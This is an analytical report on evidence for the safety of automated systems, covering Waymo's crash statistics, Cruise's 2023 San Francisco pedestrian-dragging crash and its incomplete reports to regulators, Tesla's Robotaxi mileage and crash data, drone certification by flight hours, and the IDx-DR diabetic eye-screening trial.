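Crash rates leave out some harms. Safety advocates quoted in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) call Waymo's data incomplete. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is not counted, and neither were the cars that blocked junctions during San Francisco's power cut.

Even when there is a crash, the count may not reflect the worst part of it. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. His foot was not broken, and this would count as one injury crash in the comparison however long the car stayed on his foot.

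An overall average can also hide poor results in one city. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. Suppose its cars drove five million miles in a new city and had injury crashes at the average human benchmark rate. They would have about 19 such crashes, but adding that city to the total would lower the overall reduction only from 82 to 81 per cent.

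Waymo publishes results by city, but it compares them with human drivers' results only in cities where it has driven enough miles. It left Atlanta out of the comparison in September 2025 for this reason (Waymo, 2025). New cities are therefore missing from the comparison when people there most need the information.

David Harkey, the institute's president, called Waymo's results evidence of safety "on a limited scale", but warned that the current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Three researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, some of them heavily redacted. Their study ends in 2024, and Waymo has driven four-fifths of its miles since then. The institute wants every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

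## Cruise in San Francisco: when the incident report fails

Outsiders can check a robotaxi company's safety record only if its crash reports are complete. In October 2023, Waymo's main rival, Cruise, left the worst part of a crash out of its reports. Three weeks later it lost its permits to run driverless cars in California.

### Round-the-clock service, then half the fleet

Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. It began driverless rides in the city in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run driverless taxis around the clock, despite complaints about blocked traffic and delayed emergency crews, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. San Francisco had asked the Commission to set safety requirements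 first and to let the fleets grow in increments, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023).

About a week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). Cruise was soon seeking permission to grow again, and was due to meet the DMV's director on 3 October to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet.

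### The crash

The fullest account comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and filed with the Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had disclosed, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Koopman, who combined their timelines, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

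At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side on Cyril Magnin Street, at the red light before Market Street. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street towards a crosswalk on the far side, where a woman began to cross against the pedestrian signal. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

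| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
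| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her, and a front wheel runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

She suffered severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise maintained that its car "unavoidably" hit the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the Cruise car might have done so even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman disagrees, and Exponent's figures support him. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. That was the instant she landed in the lane, so a car that waited until then would have needed to react with no delay. But the Nissan had hit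 her 2.1 seconds earlier, in view of the Cruise car's cameras. If the software had treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake, the car would have had time to stop.

The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. The car had also sped up while she was walking across its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

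### Why pulling over caused harm

According to the recall document published by NHTSA, a Cruise car either stayed where it was after a collision or pulled out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where and how hard. In this crash it should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Instead, the software classified the impact as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over.

The software used an object's last tracked position to work out where an impact had occurred. The woman was lying so low that the car's body hid all of her from its lidars, the laser sensors that tracked objects, except one raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's.

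An error in the car's map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but because the lane's edge was mislabelled, the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because the woman's body was making a wheel slip, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction.

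Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop. But pulling over is safe only if the car can detect what is around and underneath it, and a collision can prevent that.

Cruise had reasons to prefer that its cars pull over, since stranded cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. Koopman suspects this pressure influenced the design. He recommends that a car wait briefly for a remote assistant after any collision it detects. This car waited a twentieth of a second. Assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. A safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and Koopman argues that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. Exponent also accepts that an attentive human would have realised the car had hit something and would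 not have driven on without checking.

By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The car's response to having an injured person underneath it was therefore tested only once in those miles, and the car failed. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the response works at least 95 per cent of the time would take 59 successes in a row. If such a collision happens once every five million miles, that would mean about 295 million miles of driving and 59 people run over. The evidence has to come from dummies on a closed track, simulation and analysis of the collision software, and the amount of testing has to be counted in collisions instead of miles.

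The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". But that record contained almost no evidence about how the cars would respond after such a crash. The recall later covered 950 vehicles.

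### What Cruise told each agency

At 3.45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer posted in an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. By the time the company briefed regulators later that morning, more than 100 employees knew about it. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras and answer any questions, and nobody intended to mention the dragging unless asked.

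| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | What it left out | When it supplied the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call with a failing connection, then the full video file and a written report | Any spoken or written mention of the dragging | The video that afternoon, a corrected written report on 3 November |
| DMV | An emailed summary, then a video in a meeting with connection problems | Any mention of the dragging | The full video on 13 October |
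| Public Utilities Commission | A phone call | Any mention of the second movement | The full video on 19 October, with a text that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, over a working connection | Cruise did not raise the dragging, but confirmed it when asked | At the same meeting |
| Journalists | A video that ended around the moment of impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | The second movement | A blog post on 24 October |

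Two of these accounts are disputed. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting recalled playing the full video, but the DMV recalled one that ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't settle the matter. Cruise's employee also said he had offered to show the Commission the video, but the Commission's analyst denied under oath that he had made the offer.

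The written report to NHTSA is harder to explain as a technical problem. The rules required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report. Senior staff approved it, including a deputy general counsel who, according to notes of a meeting that morning, had called the dragging the "biggest issue". A week later, the paralegal filed an unreviewed update stating that there was nothing new.

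Before the DMV meeting, a Cruise executive emailed the department's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. Cruise never filed the DMV's formal collision report, which requires a description of what happened. It took the view that the report was required only for cars operating under a testing permit, and the car in the crash was operating under a deployment permit. Reporting requirements were thus lighter for cars carrying the public than for test cars.

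Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting early news stories that had left out the Nissan. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone; Cruise had given NHTSA the full video within hours. But Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, and it recorded accounts that employees were relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

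### Suspension, penalties and closure

The California DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for the full footage, and on 24 October its *Order of Suspension* (2023) immediately suspended Cruise's deployment permit. A second order suspended driverless testing. According to Cole's *California orders Cruise off the road* (2023), the DMV judged the cars unsafe for public operation and also cited misrepresentation of information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (CBS News, *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*).

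Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide a few days later. In November it recalled the 950 vehicles and prepared software that would have kept the car still after the October impact. Vogt resigned, and in December the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. GM reduced its spending on Cruise, according to Fortune (2024). By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive.

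Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle its case, and the Commission set the penalty at $112,500 in June 2024. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient conclusion.

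The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of GM's size. Losing the permits cost far more, because Cruise could no longer run its business in its home city. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

### Which duties would have caught the omission

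The morning after the crash, the DMV's director was at Cruise's offices for the meeting about a larger fleet. Two weeks later, a DMV official told Cruise that the department still wanted to finish dealing with the crash before returning to the expansion plan. If no other agency had mentioned the dragging, the DMV could have decided on the next stage without knowing about the most important failure so far.

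Statistics can correct for failures missing from a log at random, but not for an omission like this. A company has the strongest motive to leave out its worst failures, particularly while it is asking for permission to expand.

Cruise filed its first federal report on time, about 17 hours after the crash, when many of its staff already knew about the dragging, so an earlier deadline would not have helped. Quinn Emanuel recommended requiring the company to correct a report as soon as it learns more, and requiring a named senior engineer to approve it. Either rule would have been more useful than an earlier deadline.

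Officials did notice the second movement when they could see the raw video properly. The city officials asked about it after the first showing, and NHTSA noticed it in the file. But the video that Cruise first prepared in response to the DMV's request left out the camera angles that showed the movement best. Any rule that requires companies to hand over video therefore has to specify which cameras and what period it covers. The DMV's request was a good model because it asked for nine views, from 60 seconds before contact until police told the remote assistant to disable the car. If Cruise had been required to send this within a day of any injury, the DMV would have had the evidence more than a week earlier.

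Giving regulators independent access to the car's data would go further, because they would no longer depend on which video a company had played in a meeting. They could also check the records of remote assistants, who had seen the car pulling over. But regulators would need engineers able to interpret the data, and companies would object to exposing trade secrets.

Regulators have adopted only some of these protections. California's 2026 rules require deployed services to send the DMV copies of their federal crash reports, so a deployment permit no longer exempts a company from filing a formal crash report with the state. But a copy of Cruise's first report would have had the same omission. Federal regulators have since extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five, and both systems still depend mainly on the company's own description of what happened. Britain's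 2024 Act discourages withholding safety information more directly, by making it a crime.

Companies also don't have to report every warning sign. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, based on four incidents. Two came from the company's crash reports, and the other two, in which cars had encroached on people in crosswalks, came from public posts.

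## Tesla's Robotaxi service in Texas

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in about a dozen cars, each with an employee on board. By December 2026 its Robotaxi service had more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. The service's safety is hard for outsiders to judge because Tesla has not always made clear which miles in its announced totals had an employee aboard, and it withheld its descriptions of crashes for almost a year.

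### From a dozen cars to more than a thousand

| Date | Who could ride | Safety monitor | Cars without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Invited riders, in about 20 square miles of Austin | In the front passenger seat | None |
| January 2026 | Customers in Austin | Still in most cars | "A few" |
| September 2026 | Customers in Austin and other cities; the Cybercab joins in Austin | Still in many cars | Perhaps a quarter |
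| October 2026 | Customers in six cities with driverless service | In some cars | Perhaps half or more |
| December 2026 | Customers in the same cities, with 690 square miles open in Austin | Not stated | Unknown |

The monitor's seat affected which crashes Tesla had to report. The robotaxis run a modified version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the Level 2 system Tesla sells to customers. ArenaEV explains that with the monitor in the passenger seat and nobody at the wheel, the software counted as an automated driving system (ADS), so stricter federal reporting rules applied. Accounts differ on whether monitors always stayed in that seat. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* describes many cars in September 2026 as still having a monitor behind the wheel.

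The first rides without a monitor began on 22 January 2026, in what Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

The later shares in the table are estimates from mileage, assuming each driverless car covers 4,000 miles a month, which is in the range of Waymo's fleet. Tesla's first 380,000 driverless miles took six months, so about 16 cars could have driven them. That fits an analyst's question on Tesla's July earnings call, reported by Live in the Future, about why the fleet was still "in the dozens". The next 620,000 miles took six weeks and would have needed about 110 cars, when Texas had 420 Tesla robotaxis registered. By late October, the counter on Tesla's website was rising by about 530,000 miles a week, which implies about 570 cars, when 970 were registered in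 Texas.

The Cybercab, which entered service in Austin in September 2026, has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, so even an employee sitting in one can't steer it. Texas had registered 45 at launch and 463 by 25 October. Infobae's *En video* (2026) reported that Tesla planned to run unsupervised Cybercabs in Dallas from November, and that NHTSA was investigating how Tesla had certified a vehicle without manual controls.

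Tesla's supporters can point to some caution in this expansion. According to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Tesla's executives planned early in 2026 to enter seven more markets by the end of June. By mid-October, Tesla reported driverless miles in five of them, but not yet in Phoenix or Las Vegas. The robotaxis also stayed off highways. The small fleet caused delays for customers. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a Reuters reporter in Dallas who needed nearly two hours for a trip that normally takes 20 minutes.

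Tesla then expanded its Austin service area from about 272 to 442 square miles in November and to 690 on 2 December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

### Driverless miles and what counts as an incident

On 22 July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla did not define "notable", but the term can't cover every crash the company had to report, because its federal filings include three driverless crashes in May and three more in June.

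Even if "notable" covered every injury, 380,000 miles without one would prove little. By the zero-failure bound, that record rules out only injury-crash rates above 7.9 per million miles at 95 per cent confidence. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark for city streets, and about 2.9 in Tesla's own estimate for its routes. A fleet with the same injury-crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-four to one-in-three chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

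Tesla announced on 3 September that its Robotaxis had driven one million unsupervised miles, a sharp increase in six weeks (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). A million miles without an injury would rule out injury rates above about 3 per million miles, which is close to the human rate. But TechRadar reports the claim of no notable incidents only for the July figure, and a mileage total without a count of failures doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate.

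In October, Tesla published a fuller safety report, covering 3.11 million miles driven between 22 January and 18 October with no employee on board. About 95 per cent of those miles were in Texas. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) sets out the results and Tesla's estimates for human drivers over the same distance:

| Outcome | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers |
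|---|---|---|
| Crashes in which the robotaxi injured someone | 0 | 9.1 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 |
| Collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 |

The first zero depends on a restrictive definition. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. In its example of a crash that doesn't count, another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo counts injuries no matter who hit whom. The human estimate of 9.1 equals 2.9 per million miles, which is high enough to suggest that it includes drivers whom somebody else hit. If so, Tesla excluded those crashes from its own count but not from the human estimate.

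Another injury report is harder to reconcile with Tesla's figure of zero. In September, a robotaxi carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles an hour, and one of the riders later claimed to have sought medical care. The federal report, which The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces, classes this as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may not count hitting a pothole as a collision, or may leave out injuries it hasn't confirmed.

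The record still looks fairly good if both crashes count. Two injury crashes in 3.11 million miles give an upper limit of about 2.0 per million miles, below either human benchmark. This is the best evidence Tesla has published for its driverless service, and it suggests fewer injuries than human drivers would cause on average streets. However, the robotaxis may have driven on easier streets. The pedestrian figure shows almost nothing, because human drivers would have had about a 60 per cent chance of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

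Injury counts can also miss dangerous driving. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency's summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), records no crashes or injuries from the alleged speeding, and opening a review doesn't mean NHTSA has confirmed a defect. But if the allegation is true, none of this speeding shows up in Tesla's table.

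On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not specify whether this included supervised driving. The website's counter had stood at 3.64 million driverless miles on 25 October. To reach ten million without supervised miles, the fleet would have had to average about 1.2 million miles a week, more than twice its late-October pace. At 4,000 miles a month per car, that would take nearly all of the 1,300 vehicles. This is possible, but ten million miles is not a reliable basis for calculating a crash rate until Tesla explains the figure.

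The growth in miles is not excessive by itself. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, an assessor who started 90 per cent sure of the system and accepted a 5 per cent risk could allow it to drive up to three times the miles in its clean record. Between early September and mid-October, Tesla added about 2.1 times its record, or about 2.2 times if all ten million miles were driverless. But the method assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, and in those three months Tesla also introduced the Cybercab and more than doubled its area in Austin.

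### Forty-three crash reports

Early press coverage suggested that Tesla's robotaxis crashed far more often than human drivers. By November 2025, Tesla had reported nine crashes with monitors on board. Jacobs uses a figure of roughly 500,000 miles, which gives one crash per 55,000 miles. The average American driver has a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. The mileage is also uncertain, since Fortune (2026) gives 700,000 miles to November, which would mean one crash per 78,000 miles. By mid-January the count had risen to 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles.

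The comparison is unfair to Tesla because, as with Waymo, the federal reports include minor scrapes that police records miss. Electrek estimates that human drivers crash once every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included, but that figure is also a national average that includes motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than cities.

*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) gives another version, putting Tesla's crash rate at nearly four times the human rate. This resembles a comparison with Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision about every 225,000 miles. But that estimate only includes collisions in which an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. Many of the robotaxi crashes wouldn't qualify. Across all 43 reports filed by November 2026, the robotaxi's median speed just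 before the crash was 1 mile an hour.

The insurers' institute kept only 22 per cent of the crashes it reviewed for its comparison with human drivers. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, roughly three would remain, or 3.8 per million miles, compared with the institute's rate of 3.5 for human drivers in Austin. Tesla's share could easily be higher, since the reporting rules now leave out the least costly minor crashes, but the apparent fourfold or ninefold gap could come largely from comparing different kinds of crash.

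The same figures are also biased in the other direction, because every one of those miles had a monitor who could intervene. Fortune (2025) reproduced a July 2025 post in which a rider described a monitor intervening at a railway crossing. Because there was no collision, such an event would not appear in the crash reports, however dangerous it might have become without the monitor.

Until May 2026, outsiders could not settle these arguments by reading the crash descriptions, because Tesla had all of them redacted as confidential business information. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora publish theirs. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) also reports that Tesla took five months to update its report of a July 2025 crash to say that someone had been hospitalized.

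The crash descriptions released in May covered 17 crashes up to March 2026, all with monitors on board. Most of those reporters picked out were minor, such as two clipped mirrors and a collision with a dog, which survived. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* (2026), a vendor's blog, repeats a Tesla news account's count that puts the ADS at least partly at fault in six of the crashes. That count needs an independent check, which anyone can now make because the descriptions are no longer secret.

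By November 2026, the total number of crashes had reached 43. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) attributes 19 to cars with monitors and 24 to driverless cars. It describes a surge in driverless crashes, from three a month to nine in August and six in September. But mileage rose faster than crashes, so on these numbers the driverless crash rate fell. The driverless fleet had nine crashes in roughly its first 400,000 miles, or about 22 per million miles, and then 15 in roughly the next 1.6 million, or about 9 per million. Late reports may still raise the second rate.

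Tesla still withholds its descriptions of some crashes. Of the eight Cybercab crashes in the federal data, four happened in the Austin service, at 5 miles an hour or less and without injuries. The other four involved test drivers in Cybercabs with steering wheels. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) lists one at 53 miles an hour in Philadelphia and two with minor injuries elsewhere. Tesla filed these four under driver assistance and redacted the descriptions, so the only public evidence about how Cybercabs behave at higher speeds includes no explanation of what went wrong.

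### When a remote driver has the controls

Two of the 17 accounts released in May described crashes in which an employee was driving the car remotely. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move and its monitor asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barrier at 9 miles an hour. Both speeds were within Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour for remote driving.

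Three more crashes under remote control followed between May and August, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. The cars hit a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin, the last two at about walking pace or slower. In four of the five crashes, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. These crashes are consistent with Tesla's claim that its cars are Level 4, because a Level 4 system is allowed to stop safely and wait for a person to drive it out. But they show that the service still used human drivers after Tesla removed the monitor.

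In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Motorhead found no crashes that happened while a car was being driven remotely. Waymo has a tool that lets trained staff remotely move a blocked car at up to 2 miles an hour, but the company told Senator Markey in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

Remote driving is useful when a car would otherwise block a street. In February 2026 Tesla argued to California's regulators that its combination of human drivers and remote operators was more dependable than Waymo's approach, and cited the San Francisco power cut. The argument is plausible for one stuck car, but a citywide failure would require many remote drivers at once, each with a working connection. Tesla does not publish how often its remote drivers take over, so five crashes could mean that remote driving is dangerous or that Tesla uses it thousands of times a month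 for awkward manoeuvres.

In two of the five reports, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the driver field, and in all five it recorded the ADS as engaged. A researcher who used only those fields would attribute a remote operator's steering to the software and miss that the software had got stuck first.

### Can supervised customer miles stand in for driverless ones?

Tesla's main advantage over its rivals is the number of miles its customers drive. In the year to October 2026, cars using FSD (Supervised) drove 9.48 billion miles in North America, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. They had 1,579 major collisions, meaning crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint. Tesla compares the rates as follows:

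| How the car was driven | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD and a supervising driver | 6.01 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.03 million |
| Average American car (Tesla's estimate) | 0.66 million |

Tesla can train its software on this driving, which contains many more unusual situations than any test fleet would meet. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about 95 times a year. This is a strong argument for using customers' miles to find hazards and build test scenarios, provided the cars record such events and engineers recognise them.

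The table measures a different thing, the safety of FSD together with the person watching it. As with a safety driver in a test car, the crash rate of the software alone depends on the share of crashes that the person prevents. If customers prevent 66 per cent of the major collisions that FSD would otherwise have, the software alone is no safer than a Tesla driven by hand. At 89 per cent, its advantage over the average American car disappears too. At 99 per cent, it would have a major collision every 60,000 miles, eleven times the average rate. (These figures treat all collisions as equally preventable, which they aren't, since a driver can do little about being rear-ended.)

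Nobody can determine the right percentage from Tesla's collision counts. Martinez, who hosts a crowd-sourced FSD project, told Fortune in July 2025 that the system still ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road too often to be ready. His examples show that drivers have mistakes to correct, but not how many of those mistakes would have ended in a crash. Drivers also don't catch every mistake. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies further deaths in which one of Tesla's assistance systems was reported as active, though redactions make it hard to establish the system's part in them.

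Customers' driving also differs from robotaxi work. More than half of it is on highways, where the robotaxis don't yet go, and customers can turn FSD off when a street looks difficult. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, so if a driver takes over earlier to escape a bad situation and then crashes, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

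Tesla could make the customer record much more useful by estimating what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did for its test drivers in 2020. It could also run robotaxis with and without monitors on the same streets, with the same software, and compare crashes and takeovers. Cars with monitors had about 17 reported crashes per million miles up to January, and driverless cars had about 12 up to September. These totals can't replace that comparison because the driverless cars had newer software and may have had easier routes.

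For now, the 3.11 million driverless miles are better evidence about driverless safety than the 9.48 billion supervised ones. No airbags deployed during the driverless miles, which rules out a deployment rate above about one per million miles. It would take about 18 million driverless miles without a major collision to show that the cars match the supervised rate of one per six million miles.

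## Flight hours and patients in place of miles: drones and medical software

The zero-failure bound of about 3/n applies to flight hours and patients as well as miles, but the right unit to count depends on the system. For delivery drones, the US aviation regulator counts flight hours. For software that screens photographs of the eye, the useful unit is a patient, and for some errors only patients who have the disease should be counted. For an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah, the useful unit is a renewal, although the state's agreement counts patients.

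### Drones: hours in the air

A delivery drone has nobody on board, so most of the danger is to people underneath. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is roughly

crashes per hour × people in the path of a falling drone × chance that the impact kills

Suppose a falling drone hits anyone within an area of 10 square metres and kills half of those it hits. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, each crash would kill 0.005 people on average. If the regulator accepted one death in ten million flight hours, the drone could crash once every 50,000 hours, and demonstrating that would take 150,000 hours without a crash. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, 1,500 hours would be enough.

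The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed similar logic in 2020, when it proposed criteria for certifying several small drones. In durability and reliability testing, the manufacturer flies the drone for an agreed number of hours without a failure that leads to a crash, a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing in the wrong place. The proposals tied the testing to the population density below the drone. After public comments, the FAA (2022) tied it instead to the limits set for the drone's operating environment. These limits can still restrict flights over people, but they are closer than population density to a car's operational design domain.

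This kind of testing is for "low-risk" drones, and a standard from ASTM (2020), an American standards body, lists the conditions. The drone must be electric, stay below 400 feet and keep away from open-air crowds. Its kinetic energy may not exceed 25,000 foot-pounds, about that of a 100-kilogram object moving at 58 miles an hour, so a "low-risk" drone can still do harm. One pilot may supervise up to 20 aircraft, and with 20 would have an average of three seconds per minute for each.

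In September 2022, the Matternet M2 became the first non-military drone to get a US type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Matternet (2022) announced that the four-year evaluation "proves the safety and reliability" of the drone, but failure-free hours can't prove that much. If a drone flew 1,000 hours without a crash, for example, its true crash rate could still be as high as one crash every 333 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100 drones, each flying five hours a day, would average three crashes every two days.

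Flight hours also say little about rare emergencies, so manufacturers have to create these deliberately. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), its proposal for the M2, required tests showing that the drone could regain its command link after losing it and that the pilot could safely end a flight. A thousand ordinary hours might include no lost link at all. (The same problem arose with Cruise's response to a collision, which five million miles had tested only once.)

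The FAA writes these criteria for one design at a time. In August 2025 it proposed general Part 108 rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. A manufacturer would declare that its drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, and would no longer need a type certificate. The number of people below would still limit where the drone could fly. A delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could operate no more than 100 active drones, whereas California's permits for driverless cars do not limit fleet size.

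### Eye screening: a trial with pass marks

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. The software IDx-DR looks for this damage in photographs taken by a trained assistant at an ordinary clinic. It recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to make this recommendation without a clinician interpreting the photographs.

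Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Before the trial, they set a threshold of 85 per cent for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the software refers, and 82.5 per cent for specificity, the share of other patients whom it correctly doesn't refer. Specialists at a separate centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. The comparison covered 819 patients:

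| Specialists' finding | Software refers | Software does not refer |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild disease or none (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

The sensitivity was 87.4 per cent and the specificity 89.5 per cent. The published paper gives 87.2 and 90.7 per cent because it corrects for the trial's deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients. Both measures passed their thresholds, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82 to 91 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below its threshold.

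A few hundred patients were enough because the software's errors are common. It missed 25 of the 198 diseased patients, or about one in eight, which is enough to estimate the miss rate to within about five percentage points. Estimating a human-like rate of road deaths with the same relative precision would take billions of miles. But the trial provides little evidence about rare errors. If an unusual eye condition caused a serious mistake in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 900 would have only a 9 per cent chance of including such a case.

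The choice of unit also matters within the trial, because only patients with significant disease count toward the estimate of how often the system misses it. Recruiting 6,000 more patients like the 621 without significant disease would not make that estimate more precise.

A miss rate of one in eight would be intolerable if each miss immediately blinded someone, but retinal disease usually progresses slowly and patients are supposed to return every year. If misses in successive years were independent, the software would miss the same patient twice only about 1.6 per cent of the time. The actual figure is probably higher, because whatever hid the disease from the software the first time may hide it again.

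Results also depend on what counts as disease. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System* (van der Heijden, Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on 898 patients in a Dutch diabetes programme. Sensitivity was 91 per cent under one grading system and 68 per cent under another that classed more patients as needing referral.

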